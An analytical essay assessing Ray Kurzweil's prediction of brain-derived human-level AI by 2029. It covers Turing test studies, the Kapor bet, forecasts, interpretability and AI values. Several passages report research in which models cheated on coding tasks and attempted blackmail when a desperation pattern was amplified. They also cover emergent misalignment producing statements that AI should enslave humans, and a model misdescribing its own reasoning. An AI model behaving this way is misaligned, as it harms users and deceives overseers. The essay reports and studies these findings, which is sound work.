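Language models easily meet the loose definition. Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist, described deep networks in *Science* in 2019 as a "highly reductionist" way to model the circuits of the cortex. Kurzweil's 2024 description of neural networks as at least roughly modelled on mammalian brains requires no closer resemblance. By that standard, Rosenblatt had reverse-engineered part of the brain by 1958.

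Even on the loose reading, the prediction could have failed, because programmers might have reached human-level AI by writing rules. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1959, searched for proofs by combining axioms one step at a time. Kurzweil gives an example with ten axioms to choose from at each of twenty steps, which makes 10²⁰ possible sequences. At 100,000 operations a second, a 1959 computer would have needed about 30 million years to try them all, even at one operation per sequence. The 2023 Google system he cites would need about four seconds. Cheaper computing therefore helped rule-based programs too, and the hardware trend alone did not guarantee that neural networks would do better.

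The best-known attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its programmers encode facts that people rarely bother to state, such as that a dropped egg will break. If Cyc had become a human-level AI, Kurzweil's prediction about the path would have been wrong even under the loose reading. That outcome was unlikely in 2005 but not absurd, and some researchers still thought hand-coded knowledge would be essential.

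AI could also have come from statistical methods that don't use neural networks. Google Translate relied mainly on counts of matching phrases until 2016, and Kurzweil's own hidden Markov models were another candidate. The loose reading excludes both if taken literally. But Kurzweil had already likened his models to the neocortex, so he would probably have counted their success as support for his forecast. If "inspired by the brain" covers any system that learns patterns in a hierarchy, handwritten rules are almost the only plausible kind of AI that would have counted against the forecast.

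## Is the 2029 date holding?

We can check the date without settling how much language models are based on the brain. Kurzweil tied 2029 to three standards: passing a Turing test, passing the much longer Turing test in his bet with Mitch Kapor, and matching people across the whole range of human abilities. Some of these are much harder than others, so his forecast could be right by one standard and wrong by another.

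Kurzweil has not moved the date. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he repeated that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as the ability to do anything a human can do. He thought it would probably happen sooner but saw no reason to change the prediction. Asked why he had been right when others were not, he pointed to his graph of computing prices and did not mention brain research. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by a date of around 2029. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that putting language and purpose into a machine had "already been done", but he gave no new date.

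### The short Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known recent experiments. Their test, like Turing's, had three parties. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is the person. Judges who guess will pick the program half the time on average, so a score near 50% means that judges can't tell the two apart. A much higher score means that they find the program more convincing than the person.

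According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges talked with two partners on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine. The participants were 126 students at the university and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In some conversations, Jones and Bergen told the language model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang. They later recruited 205 more people and extended the conversations to fifteen minutes.

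| Program | Length | Judged human, with persona | Judged human, without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 5 minutes | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | – | 21% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | – | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 15 minutes | 56% | – |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | – | 17% |

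Jones and Bergen first reported the five-minute results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human competitors nearly three times out of four. GPT-5 did worse in the longer test, but the extra ten minutes may not be the reason, because the model and the judges were also different. Llama's score was the same at both lengths.

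ELIZA's scores suggest caution about the judges' verdicts. It follows simple rules written sixty years ago, yet almost a quarter of the judges in the five-minute test thought it was the person. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose as human whoever made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something, or answered bluntly. The students did slightly better than the Prolific judges, possibly because they could ask about life on campus.

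A Finnish team expected its own language and culture to be harder for a machine to imitate. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which judges identified the machine 17 times, got it wrong 16 times and were undecided 3 times. The team had decided in advance to subtract wrong answers from correct ones and divide by the number of games, so that guessing would score 0 and perfect detection 1. The judges scored 0.03 and the model passed, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had a modest advantage over guessing.

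All these judges were strangers chatting by text for a few minutes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, notes that judges who are experienced or know language models well are better at spotting AI. Its review of earlier studies also found that people who only read a transcript did worse than chance. Judges seem to spot AI mainly by asking their own questions, and skilled questioners may do better.

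Kurzweil has rejected a claimed pass before. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil talked to the program, was unimpressed and published the transcript. Jones and Bergen's evidence is far stronger than the contest's, because they compared each machine directly with a person and repeated the result with new judges.

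Machines have therefore passed the short version of the test, about four years before the deadline. Passing is weaker evidence of their abilities than Kurzweil expected, because GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate. Kurzweil had thought no trick would let a machine pass. According to UC San Diego, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

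### The bet with Kapor

Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

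The full rules are in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three chooses the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send a representative, and together they pick the third member. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people, whom the rules call foils. Every interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours typing and the whole trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The computer then has to succeed in two ways:

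- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

This is a much harder test than Jones and Bergen's. Two hours is 24 times as long as their standard conversation, and the judge spends all of it with one candidate. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues that there is no single Turing test, and borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of the judges in the short tests had friendly conversations. Kapor's representative would presumably push for judges who know where language models go wrong. One rule does help the computer, because the bet doesn't count anyone who relies on machine intelligence as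 a human, so the judges can't use AI to analyse the answers.

Even a perfect imitator could lose a trial by bad luck. Suppose each judge knows that one candidate is a machine and picks it at random. The computer then fools any one judge with probability 3/4, and the chance that it fools at least two of the three is:

3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 84%

The ranking is riskier, because a computer no different from the human foils has only a somewhat better than even chance of finishing in the top half, with ties counting in its favour. A session includes at least three trials, and Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify whether the computer must pass all of them or only one. If it must pass them all, a machine that nobody can tell from a person would probably fail. The committee will have to settle this before the final session in 2029.

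The bet still appears to be open. Kurzweil, other committee members or the foundation can call a session early, although anyone but the foundation must pay for it. There is no sign that an official session has taken place or that either man has conceded. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked whether a machine would pass under the bet's terms. Forecasters put the chance at 85% in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which counts only a result announced by the foundation, was at 60% in July 2025. Both estimates are more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

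### Pretending to be less capable

A machine that takes this test in 2029 will have to hide most of what it can do. A judge could ask it to translate a paragraph into six languages or prove a theorem, and a quick, correct answer would give it away. It will also have to invent a childhood, a job and a body. Kurzweil and Kapor foresaw that part, and their rules allow both the computer and the human foils to make up their histories.

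Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, which is a practical problem for Kurzweil because AI companies try to train their models to be honest. In comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, an anonymous forecaster argues that nobody will ever train a machine to lie as thoroughly as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. The forecaster also suggests that the bet could end without a test, either because Kurzweil concedes that he has no machine to enter or because Kapor concedes that AI could pass if anyone wanted it to.

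The first prediction is probably too strong. Jones and Bergen got commercial models to play a person for fifteen minutes using only instructions. Llama's weights are free to download, so anyone with enough money could train a version for the bet. Keeping an invented life consistent for two hours in front of three suspicious judges is harder, but developers can train that sort of skill.

Kurzweil and Kapor can also agree to change the rules if they prove unfair or conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. They would have good reason to do so if a machine failed only because it was obviously too clever. Some researchers would prefer to stop comparing machines with people altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* against judging AI by how well it imitates, matches or replaces a person.

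By this standard, it is unclear whether the 2029 date will hold. The necessary skill looks attainable by then, but someone also has to build a machine for the purpose, enter it and get it past a committee that includes Kapor.

### Human level in the full sense

Kurzweil's 2005 definition of human level included conversation, creativity, physical skill and understanding emotions. Machines are now far ahead of most people in some of these areas and well behind in others.

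AI models are furthest ahead in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", Retraction Watch, October 2026). "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Few mathematicians could do that for even a handful of the problems.

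Some of the newest results concern questions that specialists had worked on for decades. "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes how another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly, and a computer has checked the main proof.

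Results on paid work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers completed for clients, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

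That is a sixteenfold improvement in little more than a year, though the best agent still falls short on nearly three projects in five. The human standard is probably somewhat below 100%, because a second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first. A freelancer also usually works in one field, while the agents had to attempt all of them. If progress continues at roughly this pace, agents should reach professional level in remote work before 2029.

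The gap between mathematics and freelance work fits an argument by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs that a program marks right or wrong, but nobody has a similar program for deciding whether a client will like a design.

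Emotional understanding is open-ended too. The persona experiments suggest that models handle ordinary social chat by text very well, at least for 15 minutes. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, where the best system passed as human only 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. In Chinese the figures were 37% and 70%. Several of the systems were a generation old when the study came out in February 2026, and newer ones may do better. But Kurzweil listed tone of voice among the things language models were missing in 2024, and this evidence suggests it was still a weakness two years later.

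The forecast is most at risk on physical skill, where the evidence is also thinnest. The encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* reports that MIT researchers demonstrated a system in December 2025 that builds furniture on spoken request. When a user asks for a simple stool, a robotic arm assembles one from standard parts within five minutes. That is impressive, but a fixed arm with prepared parts avoids most of the difficulties a robot would face in an ordinary home.

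Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a better test, in which a robot must enter an average American home it has never seen and work out how to make coffee. It has to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar machine, and handle cups and water without breaking or spilling anything. In July 2025, forecasters on Manifold gave a 39% chance that a robot able to do this would exist before 2029.

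Kurzweil expected machines to clean houses before they mastered language, but they learned language first. The 2029 date is therefore on course for mental work but unsettled for physical skill, where it looks quite possible that machines will miss it.

### The claim that it has already happened

Some academics think human-level AI has already arrived. In the *Nature* paper *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argued that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The four were a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist.

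Chen and colleagues started from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They dropped requirements that nobody applies to people, such as being perfect, knowing every subject or making great discoveries. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they set out three levels of evidence: basic literacy and conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that models had reached the first two, which is more than we ask of one another. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do because we can't look inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues wanted to treat machines the same way.

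Chen and colleagues also rejected the idea that intelligence needs a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Philosophers criticised this step in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues' article first defines AGI by what humans can do and then calls it a human-centred bias to include motor control, which humans have. They could answer that they meant only cognitive tasks, but Kurzweil can't, because his definition includes movement.

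Other critics objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. On the same page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a lookup table so large that it held a suitable reply to every possible message, and so behaved perfectly without understanding anything. In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argued that engineers already know that training to predict tokens produces a language model's output, so there is no need to explain the output by intelligence.

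Vannacci's argument seems to prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that people are not intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely in terms of neurons. Knowing how developers trained a network is also very different from knowing what it learned. Maudlin's lookup table is a stronger objection to the claim that good behaviour guarantees intelligence. But neither objection affects the 2029 date much, because Kurzweil's definition concerns what machines can do, however they do it.

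Gary Marcus, who had criticised Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex in 2012, addresses ability more directly in a reply written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence originally meant flexible, reliable performance in new situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of it. In one experiment they cite, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but people became less confident when the evidence was weak, while the models tended to stay confident.

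Part of this reply is now out of date. It played down AI's mathematical results as new combinations of known techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes unsolved mainly because few people had tried them. Nobody could call the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture neglected. The reply also described long tasks as a weakness, but agents have since become much better at freelance projects. Its point about reliability holds up better. An agent that does excellent work on two projects and fails on the next three is not yet a substitute for a competent professional, even if its best work is better than theirs.

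Chen and colleagues may well be right by their own definition, but human-level AI under Kurzweil's broader definition did not exist in February 2026 and still does not.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree by decades about what comes next, partly because they are predicting different things.

The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario "AI 2027". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as the point where a company would rather give up all its human researchers, even the best, than give up AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which it equates with automating all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody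 deliberately slows development much.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR calculated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then extended several trends. The growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions gave a date by the end of 2027, and companies' own reports of productivity gains gave mid-2028.

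All of these dates fall before 2029, but they depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, although they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. The group's forecasts also change a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to replace a company's programmers in mid-2028. Seven months later, the whole group expected AI to replace the company's researchers before mid-2028.

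Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He gave both estimates in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026).

Larger panels have been more cautious still. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. Lee contrasts the panel's careful definition of AGI with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

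| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Companies would choose AI alone over the best human researchers alone | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Rapid self-improvement makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
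| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |
| *State of AI Report 2026*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

The 2050 median is surprisingly late, because its definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. The panel answered months before the autumn's mathematical results and the jump in Remote Labor Index scores, and some members would probably give an earlier date now. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts was especially reliable.

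Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how quickly people and organisations adapt will determine how soon AI changes the world. If they are right, machines could reach Kurzweil's standard in 2029 while most workplaces still look much as they do today. That would not count against his forecast, which is about what machines can do, not how widely people use them.

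Erdil's full automation is the only milestone in the table that clearly seems to require machines with a person's physical skills, and it has one of the latest dates. The 2027 forecasts could come true without a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But an AI that could outdo the best engineers would presumably also speed up robotics. If Lifland and colleagues are right, such an AI would have about two years to do so before Kurzweil's deadline.

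## Which other expectations depended on AI being copied from the brain?

Kurzweil expected brain research to have other results besides human-level AI. He thought the people who built intelligent machines would understand how the machines worked, and that the machines would be human in character. He also expected the research to give people insight into themselves and lead to new treatments for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, stroke and sensory disabilities.

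The medical benefits never depended on AI. In 2005 Kurzweil could already point to cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, and to brain stimulators for Parkinson's patients that could receive new software after surgery. Ted Berger's memory implant later helped a small group of epilepsy patients. Patients can still get these benefits if engineers build AI by another method, but they have to wait longer when brain research runs late, as most of Kurzweil's programme has. AI has also given medicine some help. In his 2024 introduction, Kurzweil credits neural networks with starting to lead to major medical discoveries by simulating biology.

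The delay has done more to hold back insight into ourselves. Kurzweil hoped that working models of the brain would explain why people differ and what has gone wrong in a disturbed mind. Researchers don't have such models for the regions involved, and a language model can't replace them because it can't show what is wrong with a particular person's brain.

### Would the builders have understood their machines?

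Kurzweil's plan was to understand the brain before building AI based on it. He defended this order against W. French Anderson, a geneticist who compared researchers to a bright boy taking apart a watch. The boy can perhaps put it back together, but if he tries to improve it he will probably damage it, because he can't see the calculations behind the strength of each spring. Kurzweil replied that tens of thousands of scientists were testing each model carefully before moving to the next, and that nobody planned to rearrange the brain's parts without a detailed analysis at every stage.

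Even this plan would have left much unexplained, because the machines would have acquired most of their knowledge through learning. Kurzweil knew that learning systems find rules nobody gave them. His engineers never programmed their speech recogniser with the fact that English has about 44 basic sounds. It learned the patterns from recordings, including some that human experts had not noticed.

He also described a stranger case, in which Jon Bird, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The winning design was a simple radio that picked up a hum from a nearby computer, and it worked only at that exact spot on the table. Bird knew precisely how his evolutionary program worked, but he still had to find out what it had made.

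Developers of language models know the full training procedure, since they wrote it, but they did not decide what each part of the finished network would do. Kurzweil expected builders of brain-based AI to know what the parts did too, at least for whole regions. For example, an engineer who had copied the brain's circuits for fear would know where to find them in the machine.

By 2024 Kurzweil had stopped promising this and warned that neural networks can become a "black box" whose answers nobody can explain. He mentioned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, but said it was unclear how well this would work as networks became more complex.

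Interpretability researchers are doing to artificial networks what Kurzweil wanted neuroscientists to do to brains, and they have much better access. They can record every unit in a model, repeat a run exactly, and change a single connection. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a small Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones digits and carrying the 1, which was a plausible explanation but did not match its actual calculation.

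This is real understanding, but only of a small part of a model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) linked a model's internal activity to behaviour beyond arithmetic. Anthropic researchers had one of their models write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers could find a cause of bad behaviour inside the network and change it, but this is far from a full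 account of how the model makes decisions.

These results also count against Kurzweil's belief that good models of the brain would follow quickly once scanners supplied the data. Interpretability researchers have complete data on a system much simpler than a brain, and they still understand only parts of it. Even with a perfect brain scanner, neuroscientists might have understood only parts of the brain.

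### From a brain's design to human values

On page 30 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". He added that nonbiological forms of intelligence would still derive from biological design. Two pages later, he wrote that he expected these machines to have great respect for their biological heritage.

The word "human" has two meanings here. In chapter 7, Kurzweil defined being human as belonging to a civilisation that seeks to extend its boundaries. By that definition, any machine that people build and use as part of their civilisation could count as human, including a language model, and nobody needs to scan a brain. The more interesting claim is that machines would have a human character, with feelings and values people would recognise. Kurzweil never set out an argument for this step by step, but his remarks suggest one:

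- Engineers will take the machine's main methods from the human brain, including the regions that handle emotion and moral judgement.
- A machine that uses those methods will think and feel much as people do.
- It will therefore care about the things people care about.

The first step was part of his plan. He regarded emotional intelligence, in which he included a moral sense, as the brain's most complex ability, and he wanted machines to have it. He was encouraged that only about 80,000 spindle cells seemed to deal specifically with high-level emotions, compared with billions of neurons for perception and planning. Spindle cells become much more numerous between the ages of one and three, when children also begin to deal with moral questions.

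The last step is the weak one, because human brains also produce cruelty. Kurzweil came close to raising this objection at the end of chapter 4, in an imaginary conversation in which Sigmund Freud asks whose brain the scientists will reverse-engineer and suggests a genius, a child or a serial murderer. Kurzweil answers that they will ultimately study all of them, and that something must have gone wrong in the murderer's brain.

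That answer depends on cruelty being a fault that engineers could find and leave out. Some murderers may have such a fault, but people with ordinary brains also do terrible things. Kurzweil mentions elsewhere in the book that about a hundred million people died in two world wars, and most of the soldiers and officials involved presumably had nothing wrong with their brains. Since the same basic design can produce both kind and cruel people, copying it does not determine which kind of machine results, and someone still has to choose the machine's values and find a way to teach them.

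Kurzweil planned to change some of the brain's design. He thought some human emotions suit our frail bodies, and that engineers would redesign those emotions for machines with more durable bodies. But some of what makes people considerate may depend on that frailty, because people can be hurt and need one another's help. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and can copy itself might not need anyone's help.

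Another of Kurzweil's imaginary speakers, the machine-breaker Ned Ludd, objects that calling such machines human is like calling people bacteria because we evolved from bacteria. Kurzweil replies that extending our intelligence is the next step in evolution. This doesn't answer the objection, since people inherited a great deal from bacteria but no concern for the interests of bacteria.

The inference still has some value, because a machine with working copies of the circuits for empathy could at least feel empathy, which we can't assume of an arbitrary design. Brain-derived machines might have been easier to raise well, but they would still have needed a good upbringing.

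### Human traits from human writing

Language models may have acquired human traits without any of those circuits. Representing what a writer believes, wants and feels helps a model predict what that person will write next, so a model trained on enough human writing should learn a good deal about human character. Developers can then train it further to behave like one particular character, usually a helpful assistant.

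The emotion study supports this account. The model had a pattern for desperation that nobody had designed, and strengthening it changed the model's behaviour roughly as one might expect desperation to change a person's. This does not show that the model feels anything, but a representation that works like an emotion may matter as much as a feeling for predicting what a machine will do.

Other evidence suggests that the resemblance is shallow or easily changed. In the Turing test experiments, much of GPT-4.5's human manner came from a persona it could take on or drop. In the addition example, a model described a human method but used a different one. When models rated news sources, they also lacked people's caution about weak evidence.

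The most worrying evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), which Betley and colleagues published in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and in about a fifth of its answers it gave malicious advice or made statements such as that AI should enslave humans. A newer model did so about half the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

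The bad code was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant. The model seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and to do so far beyond programming. This is partly human-like, since we also expect a person who sabotages customers to be untrustworthy in other matters. But a human programmer who picked up careless habits at work would not start to favour enslaving humanity as a result.

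In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked inside models with this problem and found a pattern that largely controlled the bad behaviour. In ordinary text, the same pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Human writing therefore has much the same weakness as the human brain. It contains villains as well as decent people, and a model that learns from all of it can imitate either. Unlike Kurzweil's brain engineers, developers can choose the texts and change a model's character with fairly little extra training, but Betley's results show that they can also change it by accident.

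### What Kurzweil said about the danger

Kurzweil did not assume that human-like design would make AI safe. In chapter 5 of the 2005 book, he wrote that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled", and in chapter 8 he called unfriendly AI an even greater threat to human survival than self-replicating nanobots. He argued that engineers might restrain nanobots by making them request a code from a central server each time they copied themselves, but that an intelligent machine would find a way around such a barrier.

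Kurzweil discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly AI", whose initial design would have to be free of errors that nobody could later correct. He found this work useful but doubted that any purely technical strategy could succeed, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. He also rejected a broad halt to research. He thought that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce a halt, and that a halt would drive development underground, where the more destructive uses would have the advantage.

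He had several other reasons for optimism. He thought an open market would help, because AI would arrive in small steps and customers would have to accept each one. He wanted people to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own societies, so that AI would develop among those values. Most importantly, he expected people to merge with AI, which would be inside their bodies and brains and would reflect their values "because it will be us". He admitted that the strategy was vague and "certainly not foolproof".

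The market argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but weaker for machines that behave badly only in rare situations and for harm to people other than the buyer. The merger argument depends on timing. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to start extending people's brains during the 2020s, so the merger would have been under way when machines reached human level. Nobody has built those nanobots, and he now expects the connection between brains and machines in the 2030s. If his dates hold, human-level AI will arrive first, in company-owned data centres, and for some years it will not be "us" in the sense he meant.

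Kurzweil returned to the subject in 2024 in a chapter called "Peril". He separates deliberate misuse from two kinds of misalignment, in which an AI system does something its developers did not want. The developers may have given it a goal that does not match what they meant, or it may have learned harmful ways of pursuing an acceptable goal. He is more hopeful about technical solutions than he was in 2005, and discusses methods such as having AI systems debate each other so that a person can spot mistakes in their answers. He also expects AI to help people defend themselves against the dangers it creates.

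Developers who could reliably understand how a network works would have a much better chance of catching harmful methods before releasing a model. Kurzweil's original plan to reverse-engineer the brain would have given them some of that ability, but he did not list it among his safeguards in 2005. He thought builders would be unable to control their machines even though he expected them to understand how the machines worked.

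## How should a forecast be scored when its date and its method come apart?

If Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI is right about the date but wrong about the method, a single score would mislead some of the people who relied on it, because they could have used the two parts for different decisions. In 2005, a government that trusted the date would have planned for human-level AI in the late 2020s, while a research funder that trusted the method would have paid for brain scanners and models of brain regions. If machines reach human level in 2029 by another method, the government will have planned well, but the funder will have learned about the brain without doing much to bring AI closer.

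An accurate date would be a reason to take Kurzweil's next date for a machine ability more seriously, but being wrong about the method is a reason to doubt his explanations of how engineers will build things. That doubt matters for his prediction that nanobots will connect brains to computers in the 2030s, because the prediction depends on one particular device.

Armstrong and Sotala, who have studied the record of AI forecasts, put proposals for building AI in a separate category called plans. A plan is a conditional prediction that if someone carries it out, it will succeed. One of their examples is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Nobody has finished carrying out that plan or Kurzweil's, so we still don't know whether either would work. Kurzweil was wrong about how soon neuroscientists would finish their part and, on the strict reading of reverse-engineering,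 about which method would supply the software first.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose Kurzweil had given both the date and the method an 80% chance, and only the date proved correct. He would score 0.04 on the date and 0.64 on the method. Averaging the two would obscure his very good score on the date and give him 0.34, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. But his 2005 list gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his actual score.

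### Three explanations for an accurate date

If the date does hold, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **The whole model was right.** Cheaper computing and brain research together set the pace of AI, roughly as Kurzweil described.
- **Only the computing trend was right.** Enough cheap computing leads to human-level AI at about this time, and the source of the software is incidental.
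- **The date was luck.** Kurzweil had no useful insight into the timing and happened to land close.

Bayes' rule shows how the evidence should change our confidence in each explanation. We multiply each explanation's starting probability by how likely the outcome was if that explanation is true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%. The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Whole model | Computing trend only | Luck |
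|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of an accurate date | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Probability after an accurate date** | **40%** | **40%** | **20%** |
| Chance that the route fails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after the route also fails** | **14%** | **57%** | **29%** |

For the date, the products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The second step works the same way and assumes that, under each explanation, the route is equally likely to fail whether or not the date is accurate.

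An accurate date makes luck a much less likely explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between Kurzweil's whole model and the computing trend alone, because the date was equally probable under both. The failure of the predicted route, reverse-engineering the brain, favors the trend over the whole model. It doesn't change the odds between the trend and luck, so the trend is still twice as likely as luck.

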